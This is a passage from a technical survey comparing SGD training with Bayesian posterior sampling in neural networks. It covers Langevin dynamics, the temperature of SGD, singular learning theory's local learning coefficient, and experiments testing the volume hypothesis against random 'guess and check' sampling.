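The most important omission is feature learning. These networks train in the lazy regime because the total distance the weights move stays bounded as the number of weights increases. The NNGP posterior also leaves out feature learning, because its kernel is fixed before any data arrive.

When an ordinary network predicts two related quantities, learning one can improve the hidden features used to predict the other. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs are independent, so learning one quantity doesn't help the network predict the other, even though both outputs share all their hidden layers.

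The results above depend on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Wenger and colleagues use a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, under which the features change during training even at infinite width. Θ is then no longer constant, and the formulas for the mean and variance don't apply.

Those formulas also assume squared error and small enough steps. For other losses, Lee and colleagues show that a wide network still trains like its linear approximation, but the trained outputs no longer have such a simple distribution. Their formulas agreed well with some networks of practical size, including a wide ResNet.

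A linear approximation of a finite network may be accurate only near the current weights. Miani shows that a single gradient step can still count as Bayesian inference in such an approximation. We linearise the network at its current weights, centre a Gaussian prior on them, and move to the most probable weights under the posterior. If the prior is very narrow, this is an ordinary gradient step with a tiny learning rate. But the prior has to be re-centred at every step, which is one reason to doubt the interpretation, and Miani calls the assumptions questionable. The procedure also gives a single setting of the weights rather than a sample from the posterior.

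The two-weight model shows how far training can depart from Bayesian inference when the network is neither linear nor wide. The table compares gradient flow from Gaussian starting weights of standard deviation s with the noiseless posterior whose prior is the same Gaussian. For each, it gives the distance from the balanced solution t = 0 within which half of the probability lies.

| s | Gradient flow | Posterior |
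|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The solutions gradient flow reaches are much more concentrated than the posterior when the starting weights are small, and more spread out when they are large. A large initial scale makes most runs nearly linear, but the NTK, a² + b², still varies from run to run, and the mismatch with the posterior remains.

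## Whether SGD's long-run distribution is a Bayesian posterior

Gradient flow stops at a single solution, so it gives a distribution only over many random starts. SGD with a constant learning rate can keep moving after it reaches a low loss. One long run then passes through many settings of the weights, spending some share of its time in each region. If these shares matched the posterior, SGD would be a form of Bayesian inference whatever the starting weights. The shares do match the posterior for one noisy version of gradient descent.

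### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight at every step:

new weights = old weights − h∇C(w) + √(2Th) z

Here C is the function to be reduced, h is a small step size, z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. After enough small steps, the probability density of the weights settles at

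p(w) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T).

This density balances two flows of probability. The downhill steps carry probability at the rate −p∇C, while the noise spreads it from denser regions to sparser ones at the rate −T∇p. The flows cancel when ∇p = −p∇C/T, and this density satisfies that equation everywhere.

Let L be the average negative log-likelihood over N training examples, and let C = NL + |w|²/2s², where the second term is, up to a constant, the negative log of a Gaussian prior with variance s². At T = 1, the long-run density is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so it is the posterior. Other temperatures give a tempered posterior, which is more spread out when T is above 1 and more concentrated when T is below 1.

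Weight decay determines the prior, since the influence of the starting weights eventually fades. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that, for a two-layer network, Langevin training at temperature T with weight decay of strength γ samples from a posterior whose prior variance is T/γ. Raising the temperature without changing the weight decay therefore also widens the prior.

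Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, uses minibatch gradients to save computation and adds noise to each step. The variance of the added noise is proportional to the step size h, while the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to h², so the added noise dominates when the steps are small enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that with a constant step size, the minibatch noise makes the samples more spread out than the posterior. Smaller steps reduce this error but also slow down the sampling.

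### The temperature of SGD

Ordinary SGD has minibatch noise but no added noise. Suppose the gradient for one example varies around the average gradient with variance c in every direction. For a batch of B examples, the noise in one SGD step then has variance η²c/B. A Langevin step of size η on the average loss L has noise of variance 2Tη. The two are equal if

T = ηc/2B,

so the temperature of SGD should be proportional to η/B. On this scale the posterior has temperature 1/N, because it depends on NL.

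Smith and Le (2017) used this analogy in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* to explain why small batches often lead to better test accuracy. The probability that a posterior sample lands near a given minimum depends on the minimum's width as well as its depth. If the loss for a single weight has two equally deep minima with curvatures 100 and 1, the flatter one is ten times as wide and receives ten times the probability, provided the prior is about the same at both. Smith and Le suggested that minibatch noise favours wide minima in a similar way, but that too much noise keeps the weights from settling into a deep minimum.

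There should then be a best amount of noise. Smith and Le measure the noise by ηN/B because they work with the summed loss. They therefore predicted that the best batch size would be proportional to both the learning rate and the number of training examples. They tested this on a network with 800 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images.

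These results support η/B as a measure of SGD's noise, but they don't establish that SGD's long-run density is exp(−L/T). That requires the noise to be equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Smith and Le note that minibatch noise has neither property, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise limits the temperature formula to special cases.

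### Curved and flat directions

Mandt and colleagues calculate the long-run distribution near a minimum where the loss is approximately quadratic. They assume small steps and Gaussian gradient noise with a constant covariance matrix. If A is the Hessian at the minimum and G is the noise covariance for one example, the distribution is Gaussian, and its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) G.

On a set of wine-quality data, the covariance of SGD's weights in a linear regression closely matched this prediction.

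The posterior near the same minimum has covariance A⁻¹/N, so its variance is small in steep directions and large in shallow ones. SGD has this pattern if G is the same in every direction. But for squared error, G equals A if the errors have variance 1 and don't depend on the input, as in the earlier case of label noise. Steeper directions then have more noise, but also a stronger pull towards the minimum that exactly offsets it, so the equation for Σ gives the same variance, η/2B, in every curved direction.

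In this example, a minimum has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0 in three directions, with N = 1,000, η = 0.01 and B = 10. The zero-curvature direction shows what happens along a continuum of solutions.

| Curvature | Posterior variance | SGD, η = 0.01 | SGD, η = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | same as the prior | same as at the start | same as at the start |

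At η = 0.01, the small-step formula gives SGD a variance 50 times the posterior's in the steepest direction and half the posterior's in the next steepest. The formula is inaccurate in the steepest direction because one step there covers the whole distance to the minimum. The exact variance in that direction is 0.001, so the mismatch is even larger.

The last column uses the learning rate that, by Mandt and colleagues' formula, brings SGD's distribution closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. SGD's variance is then about right in the steepest direction but 50 times too small in the next. No single learning rate can match both, because the posterior variances in these directions differ by a factor of 100 while SGD's are equal. Momentum doesn't help, because it only rescales Σ.

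Mandt and colleagues prove that replacing η with the matrix (2B/N)G⁻¹ gives the exact posterior under their assumptions. In the example, the learning rate becomes 0.0002 in the steepest direction and 0.02 in the next. The correction requires inverting G, which is impossible if some direction has no noise.

When G equals A, SGD has neither noise nor gradient along a flat direction of a zero-loss set, so each run keeps its starting value in that direction. Over many runs, the distribution in that direction is therefore the distribution of starting weights. If this is also the prior, the variance matches the posterior's, for the same reason that gradient flow sampled from the posterior in linear regression. Weight decay breaks this match because it pulls every run towards zero in the flat direction with no noise to oppose it. The variance then falls to zero, while the posterior's stays at s².

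Langevin dynamics does have noise in flat directions, but it can take a long time to reach the right distribution there. With s = 1, N = 1,000 and steps of 0.01 on the average loss, the influence of the starting weight halves every 69 steps in a direction with curvature 1. In a flat direction only the prior pulls on the weight, so the influence takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

SGD also departs from Langevin dynamics when minibatch noise has different principal directions from the Hessian. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chaudhari and Soatto in which the weights keep circulating around a minimum even after their distribution has stopped changing. Langevin dynamics has no such circulation at that stage, because the drift down the gradient and the diffusion from noise cancel at every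 point.

### Three distributions on the hyperbola

In the two-weight model, the flat direction is a curve and we can compare the distributions exactly. As before, the prior is the distribution of the starting weights, a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The noiseless posterior density in t is then proportional to exp(−cosh(2t)/s²).

For gradient flow, we need the distribution of D = a² − b² at the start. This equals (a − b)(a + b), a product of two independent Gaussian numbers, and such a product has a density that involves the Bessel function K₀. Converting D to t gives

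p(t) = (2 cosh(2t)/πs²) K₀(|sinh(2t)|/s²),

where K₀(x) is the integral of exp(−x cosh u) over all positive u. The density is infinite at t = 0, although the probability of any interval around it is finite.

The third procedure is SGD with label noise, which shrinks D towards zero and leaves only the balanced solutions. The table gives the probability that |t| exceeds ½, meaning that one weight's absolute value is more than e ≈ 2.72 times the other's.

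| s | Posterior | Gradient flow | SGD with label noise, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 26% | 17% | 0 |
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 0 |

The likelihood depends only on the product ab, so more data would narrow the posterior across the valley but not along it. The posterior would therefore get no closer to SGD's long-run distribution.

Langevin dynamics with the prior as its penalty reaches the result in the first column from any start, while gradient flow, which has no noise, reaches the result in the second. The difference remains however weak we make the Langevin noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes this as a question of which limit is taken first, zero noise or long time. Gradient flow removes the noise and then runs for a long time. The noiseless posterior corresponds to running for a long time at each noise level, then letting the noise go to zero.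 The two orders can give different results whenever noiseless training stays where the start has put it, as it does on the hyperbola.

Ziyin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same model and a deeper version of it. In the long run, SGD with label noise stays on the lines a = b and a = −b with probability one. These lines have no area, so any posterior with an ordinary density gives them probability zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between SGD's long-run distribution and such a posterior is therefore infinite in both directions.

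The divergence would be infinite even if the posterior were concentrated within a millionth of those lines, so it does not show that the two distributions are far apart. With s = 0.1, typical samples from the posterior are already close to SGD's solution. All of these solutions compute the same function. The result shows that SGD does not sample weights exactly from the posterior, but comparing the functions that trained networks compute requires separate experiments.

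Ziyin and colleagues also find a case where η/B has the opposite effect to a temperature. In their model, raising η/B far enough makes the two weights vary less, whereas raising a temperature would spread them out. Above a critical value of η/B, both weights collapse to zero. But the calculation treats SGD as a continuous process, an approximation that is least reliable for large steps.

The temperature analogy works better for the product ab than for the position along the hyperbola. Corlouer and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. They split the target into independent components, each with its own strength, analogous to ab in the two-weight model. With label noise, the long-run distribution of each strength is approximately exp(−loss/temperature). Without label noise, it is a single point, the one gradient flow reaches. The derivation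 assumes balanced weights from the outset, which means D = 0 in the two-weight model, so it doesn't address movement along the valley. In experiments without this assumption, the main predictions still held qualitatively.

### The local learning coefficient

The formula for the posterior near a minimum, with covariance A⁻¹/N, fails when A has zero eigenvalues. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with a measure of volume. Take a small region around a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For losses given by convergent power series, this volume behaves like

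V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings of the weights fit almost as well.

For a single weight with loss w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. For the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ = ¼. An isolated minimum with n curved directions has λ = n/2. Flat directions add nothing to λ. The earlier network has 4,203 weights and a zero-loss set of dimension 3,903, so λ = 150 at a typical point, which is half the number of equations. If the target in the two-weight model is 0, the loss is ½a²b² and the solutions are the two axes. λ is ½ at every solution, but m rises from 1 to 2 where the axes cross.

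Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out Watanabe's main result. Suppose the model can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, and compute λ from the loss averaged over unlimited data. With n training examples, the posterior probability near a solution is then proportional to

n^(−λ) (ln n)^(m−1),

apart from a factor that stays bounded as n grows. The posterior therefore concentrates where λ is smallest. If λ is ¼ near one solution and ½ near another, the ratio of their probabilities grows like n^¼, which is 10 for 10,000 examples and 100 for 100 million. The expected error of the Bayesian prediction is approximately λ/n, so the solutions that gain probability are also the ones the theory associates with better generalisation.

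On the hyperbola, λ is ½ and m is 1 at every point, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one solution to another. SGD with label noise still moves to t = 0, so its preference in this model must come from the drift towards low curvature. When the target is 0, the posterior slowly concentrates where the axes cross, and label noise drives the weights to the same point, where both are zero.

Levine calls the link between the theory and gradient descent a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of SGD training is a conjecture. Measuring λ in a trained network doesn't settle the question, because λ describes the shape of the loss around the trained weights and doesn't explain why SGD reached them. Researchers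 usually estimate it by running Langevin dynamics around those weights and recording how far the loss rises on average.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) treat these two questions separately. (Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.) They derive λ for networks with one hidden layer and the activation x². For K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as the network isn't too wide. Each unit has d + p weights, but one is redundant because the unit's input and output weights can be rescaled together without changing the function.

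They explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a smaller λ. In their experiments, the estimated λ changed at about the time test accuracy improved. The theory explains why a Bayesian learner would prefer the generalising solution, but it doesn't predict when the network will move to it, which depends on the optimiser.

### Langevin dynamics on a singular set

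*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how a Langevin process moves when the loss confines it to the zero-loss set. Larsson's analysis allows this set to have corners, crossings and changes of dimension, which the theorem of Li and colleagues about drift along the set does not.

One of Larsson's examples has two weights and the loss V = x₁⁴x₂². The solutions are again the two axes. Close to the x₁-axis the loss grows like x₂², so λ = ½ there. Close to the x₂-axis it grows like x₁⁴, so λ = ¼. The process follows

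dx = −β∇V dτ + √2 dW,

where dW is random noise and β is a large number that keeps the weights close to the axes.

Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The noise moves x₂ rapidly back and forth across the axis, which keeps the average of βV at ½. The slope of βV with respect to x₁ is 4βV/x₁, so x₁ drifts towards the origin at an average rate of 2/x₁. This drift gets stronger as x₁ gets smaller, and it overcomes the noise. From x₁ = 1, the process takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin.

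On the x₂-axis, the average of βV is only ¼ and the pull is 1/(2x₂), which is too weak to hold the process at the origin. The process therefore continues along the x₂-axis, passing through the origin from time to time, but never returns to the x₁-axis. It moves from the solutions with λ = ½ to those with λ = ¼ and stays there.

This account of the example is heuristic. Larsson's theorem covers any non-negative loss given by convergent power series, and divides the zero-loss set into pieces according to λ and m. A Langevin process can be described by its Dirichlet form, an integral that measures how quickly the process smooths out differences between nearby points. Larsson proves that, after rescaling, these integrals converge on each piece as β grows, and that the limit describes a continuous random motion within the piece. This motion can leave its piece only at the edge of the region under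 study or by reaching a piece with a smaller λ, or the same λ and a larger m.

Larsson doesn't prove that the original process converges to this motion, or that the motions on separate pieces join into a single process. The theorem also requires equally strong noise in every direction, so it applies to SGLD but not to ordinary minibatch noise or label noise. It excludes ReLU networks, whose loss has corners. Larsson's λ comes from the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theorem concerns unlimited data, and nobody has rigorously connected the two. The result gives a way for Langevin noise to reach solutions with small λ, but it is not known whether SGD does the same.

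### A posterior limited by accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to account for SGD directly. They compare late training to a fluid seeping through porous rock, where narrow passages and dead ends slow the spread. In ordinary random motion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time (an exponent of 0.5), so 100 times as many steps carry the weights 10 times as far. In one small language model they tested, the exponent was about 0.33, so 100 times as many steps would carry the weights only about 4.6 times as far. In image classifiers, the exponent was below 0.01.

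They combine this slow spread with the local learning coefficient. In a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a long-run density proportional to exp(−loss/T), with

T = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d).

Here d describes how quickly SGD explores new volume, and ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages the motion. The result is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the region. SGD can favour some solutions more than the posterior does because it can't easily reach the others.

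To test their formula relating SGD's distribution to the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on points from two interlocking crescents and sorted the solutions into clusters. The share of solutions in each cluster differed between SGD and SGLD, which stood in for the posterior. After they adjusted the SGD shares with their formula, the two sets of shares nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

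The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ξ was set to 0.5, the value that fitted best. The choice of ξ affects the direction of the correction as well as its size, since a larger λ lowers the temperature when ξ is above 1 and raises it when ξ is below 1. A stronger test would choose ξ on one task and use the same value to predict the clusters on another.

The derivation also assumes large batches and a single rate of spread for all directions late in training. The two-weight model with label noise violates the second assumption, because the noise moves the weights across the valley but hardly along it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker further assume that SGD reaches an approximately steady distribution, but acknowledge that label noise can keep the weights circulating instead.

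## Experiments comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones

Even if SGD doesn't sample weights from the posterior, it may find each function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. A direct test is to draw weights at random, discard every draw that misclassifies a training example, and compare the remaining networks, which are samples from the posterior, with trained ones. If training starts from the same distribution of weights, any difference between the two groups comes from training.

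The three-weight model abx + c shows how such a difference can arise. The sign of its output gives the class, and the only training example is x = 1, in the positive class. The weights a, b and c are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the draws that classify the example correctly, 63 per cent also put x = −1 in the positive class. If gradient flow instead starts from all the draws, including those that misclassify the example, and stops as soon as it classifies the example correctly, the figure is 50 per cent. Gradient flow changes ab at a² + b² times the rate at which it changes c, and this factor averages 2 at the start. It therefore tends to correct the output at x = 1 by raising ab, which lowers the output at x = −1.

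Random sampling is only practical for very small training sets. If a random function assigns each of 32 examples to one of two classes, it gets them all right once in about 4.3 billion tries. For larger training sets, researchers have to estimate the posterior another way.

### Function probabilities

Mingard and colleagues replaced the random networks with a Gaussian process. Their main experiment was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They ran SGD a million times on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to estimate the probability of each pattern of test labels. To estimate the corresponding Bayesian probabilities, they used the NNGP kernel, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They treated the two classes as −1 and 1, drew a million sets of test outputs from the posterior, and converted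 each output to a label by its sign.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns of labels on 100 images, but the same few tens of patterns accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found 913 patterns in both samples. These patterns carried 97.7 per cent of the probability for SGD and 99.96 per cent for the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

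The two probabilities of a given pattern typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close agreement because the Bayesian probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude. More than half of all patterns contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. Yet both methods mostly produce patterns with few errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference for good functions is already present in the untrained network. They could not check this for functions with many errors, because training produces them too rarely for them to appear in a million runs.

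They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The agreement also held for several variants of SGD, including Adam.

The comparison assumes that networks of this width behave like infinitely wide ones. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that this is approximately true before training. For cross-entropy, they also had to approximate the posterior numerically, which may be why the agreement was looser. The NTK determines the infinite-width distribution for gradient flow, which matched SGD no better than the posterior did. The functions that appeared in ten million samples from this distribution made up only 65.8 per cent of the probability under SGD.

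### When the agreement weakens

Mingard and colleagues describe the remaining differences between SGD and the posterior as second-order effects. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error rose from 1.13 per cent at batch size 32 to 2.20 per cent at 128 and 2.67 per cent at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent and made the probabilities of the most common functions similar to those at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave lower test error.

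The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. These effects are small compared with the full range of function probabilities, but they matter in practice, since changing the batch size alone more than doubled the error.

The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The average error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks'.

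They argue that the agreement depends on how much the volumes of different functions vary. If one function takes up a million times as much of weight space as another, training will probably find it far more often, even if the optimiser favours the other function by a factor of ten. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so the optimiser's bias has more influence. More training data had the opposite effect. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the posterior became more concentrated on functions with few errors, and the agreement improved.

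How closely SGD matches random sampling also depends on the distribution of starting weights. If every weight starts at zero, all runs begin at the same point, so they cannot reproduce a posterior whose prior is spread over many functions. Deep tanh networks with large random weights lose their preference for simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that the agreement between SGD and random sampling may then disappear.

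The preference for simple functions has a mathematical basis. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If K(f) is a practical estimate of this length, then under fairly general conditions the probability that random weights produce f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower this limit by a factor of about a thousand. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a network prefers simple functions.

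A 2025 follow-up by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tests this preference in random networks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the follow-up finds that function probabilities fall roughly exponentially with complexity, and that weakening this bias harms generalisation. A preference for simplicity helps only if the function to be learned is simple.

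### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that most of the volume of weights that fit the data belongs to networks that generalise well. They reported that networks found by random sampling, which they called "guess and check", generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

A short calculation shows why guess and check can generalise. Suppose a random draw computes the correct function with probability p. Such a draw always passes the check, so at least a fraction p of all draws pass. A function that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs passes n random training examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. On average over training sets, such functions therefore make up at most 0.9ⁿ/p of the draws that pass. If p is one in a million, 160 examples bring this share below 5 per cent. The number of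 examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, regardless of how many weights the network has. Pakman and colleagues attribute this argument to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues.

The calculation doesn't show that guess and check does as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Chiang and colleagues' experiments made SGD look worse than it is. Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce very large outputs, so the cross-entropy is tiny as soon as the network classifies the training data correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stalls while some examples are still close to the decision boundary.

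Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images, and found 2,000 more by guess and check. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent, while the average for guess and check hardly changed.

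Multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive constant doesn't change any classification in these networks, so the results of guess and check can't depend on the scale of the weights. SGD's results here do vary with initialisation scale, so the two methods cannot agree at every scale. Some training recipes largely remove this dependence.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved nearly all of them on the test images. SGD therefore did more than find a typical network that fits the data.

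Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with other architectures and with colour photographs, using at most 32 training images. Increasing the width improved SGD's accuracy but mostly left guess and check's unchanged. Increasing the depth reduced guess and check's accuracy, and either reduced SGD's or left it unchanged. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

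Chiang and colleagues had found that width helped guess and check. But they compared networks at equal loss after dividing the outputs by a measure of the size of the weights, and this measure behaves differently in wide and narrow networks. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output responds to the input, the trend reversed. Comparing average test accuracy avoids this problem because it requires no such adjustment.

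### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used algorithms from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test performance. They call the logarithm of this volume the entropy. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was generally better than that of networks trained with SGD and similar methods, which supports the volume hypothesis. An earlier study of small networks, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), reports a similar advantage and finds that the accuracy of the highest-volume networks rises with depth.

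*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds an even larger advantage in networks that show grokking, or delayed generalisation. It compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. The optimiser reduces the training loss so quickly that the weights get stuck in a region that generalises badly, although better solutions take up more volume.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that Yang and colleagues disagree with Peleg and Hein because they used more training data. To test this, they studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. Their base model has a convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. Its 75,958 weights have 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They also tested a model with a second convolutional layer and one with 128 hidden units. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600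 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Random guessing would practically never find a setting that classifies hundreds of images correctly, so Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk adjusted to visit every pair (A, Q) equally often. If one pair has 1,000 settings and another has 10, the walk must visit each setting of the first pair 100 times less often to balance the visits. This correction gives the ratio of the two counts.

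At each step, the walk flips a few weights, computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimates of g. It then multiplies the estimate for the pair it is at by a factor f, which makes a return less likely. Once the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f by its square root and continues, so the adjustments become finer and finer. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged weight settings. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

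The counts showed that almost all the settings that fit every training image had about the same test accuracy. Guess and check would almost certainly find a setting with close to this accuracy, so its performance can be estimated without running it. For the base model on MNIST, this accuracy was 28.5 per cent with 30 training images and 75.0 per cent with 600. Full-batch training reached 58.7 and 88.5 per cent, so its lead over guess and check fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

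The table gives the lead of gradient training over random sampling, in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Data and model | Full batch, 30 images | Full batch, 300 | Full batch, 600 | Minibatches, 30 images | Minibatches, 300 | Minibatches, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
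| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

In every row, the lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30, but it never disappeared. In four of the twelve comparisons, it grew again between 300 and 600 images.

The trend also depends on how we measure training's lead over random sampling. With 30 images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training for the base model on MNIST, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Measured by this ratio, the lead grew for all three models on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. A gap in percentage points tends to narrow as both accuracies approach 100 per cent, so part of its decline may not reflect a change in what training contributes.

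Pakman and colleagues label the two kinds of training GD and SGD, but both used Adam with a method for training binary weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the implicit bias of plain gradient descent. Minibatch training had a smaller lead because it was less accurate than full-batch training in most cases and often varied more between runs.

The amount of data may not explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues generally found random sampling ahead, while Pakman and colleagues found it behind at every size they tested. Pakman and colleagues also used binary weights, whereas the molecular dynamics used by Yang and colleagues requires continuous ones. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the advantage of high-volume solutions disappeared once the network was wide enough. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the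 journal version of Yang and colleagues' paper, likewise reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. Width may therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width can make guess and check fail. Guess and check draws random weights until the training loss falls below a chosen threshold. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. For example, if a rank-one 2 × 2 matrix has first row 1, 2 and a second row that starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. The model represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them.

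The theorem covers activations for which negating the input negates the output, such as tanh or no activation. As the width grows, the entries of the random product become independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, knowing that three entries are close to 1, 2 and 3 therefore doesn't help predict the fourth, and guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

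Gradient descent can succeed on the same kind of problem, according to a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues that Alexander and colleagues cite. The theorem covers two linear layers with very small random starting weights. If the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, gradient descent recovers the true matrix with high probability. Together, the two theorems prove that training sometimes generalises where random sampling does not.

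Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction much more than the others. A deep linear network is therefore biased towards rank-one matrices before it is fitted to any data. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the true matrix has rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls in proportion to one over the depth. They assume the same kind of measurements and normalise the random weights so that their product keeps a fixed size.

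Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements tested both results. With linear and tanh activations, guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent did well throughout. Guess and check showed the same trends with leaky ReLUs, which the theorems do not cover.

These results don't carry over directly to image classifiers. In the factorisation model, each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single nonzero entry. The inputs for different columns don't overlap, so their outputs become independent in a wide random network. Photographs usually do overlap, so their outputs remain correlated and a random network that fits one image can still be informative about another. Depth helps in the theorem because it produces a preference for rank one, which is the rank of the true matrix. Peleg and Hein's image tasks had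 no such match, and guess and check got worse with depth.

The width theorem also assumes a loss threshold that stays fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't show whether guess and check would generalise if the threshold were stricter for wider networks.

### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can start from trained weights and estimate the volume around them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define a neighbourhood of weights whose predictions stay close to those of the trained network, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 over a set of test inputs. The local volume is the probability that a weight setting drawn from the initialisation distribution falls in this neighbourhood.

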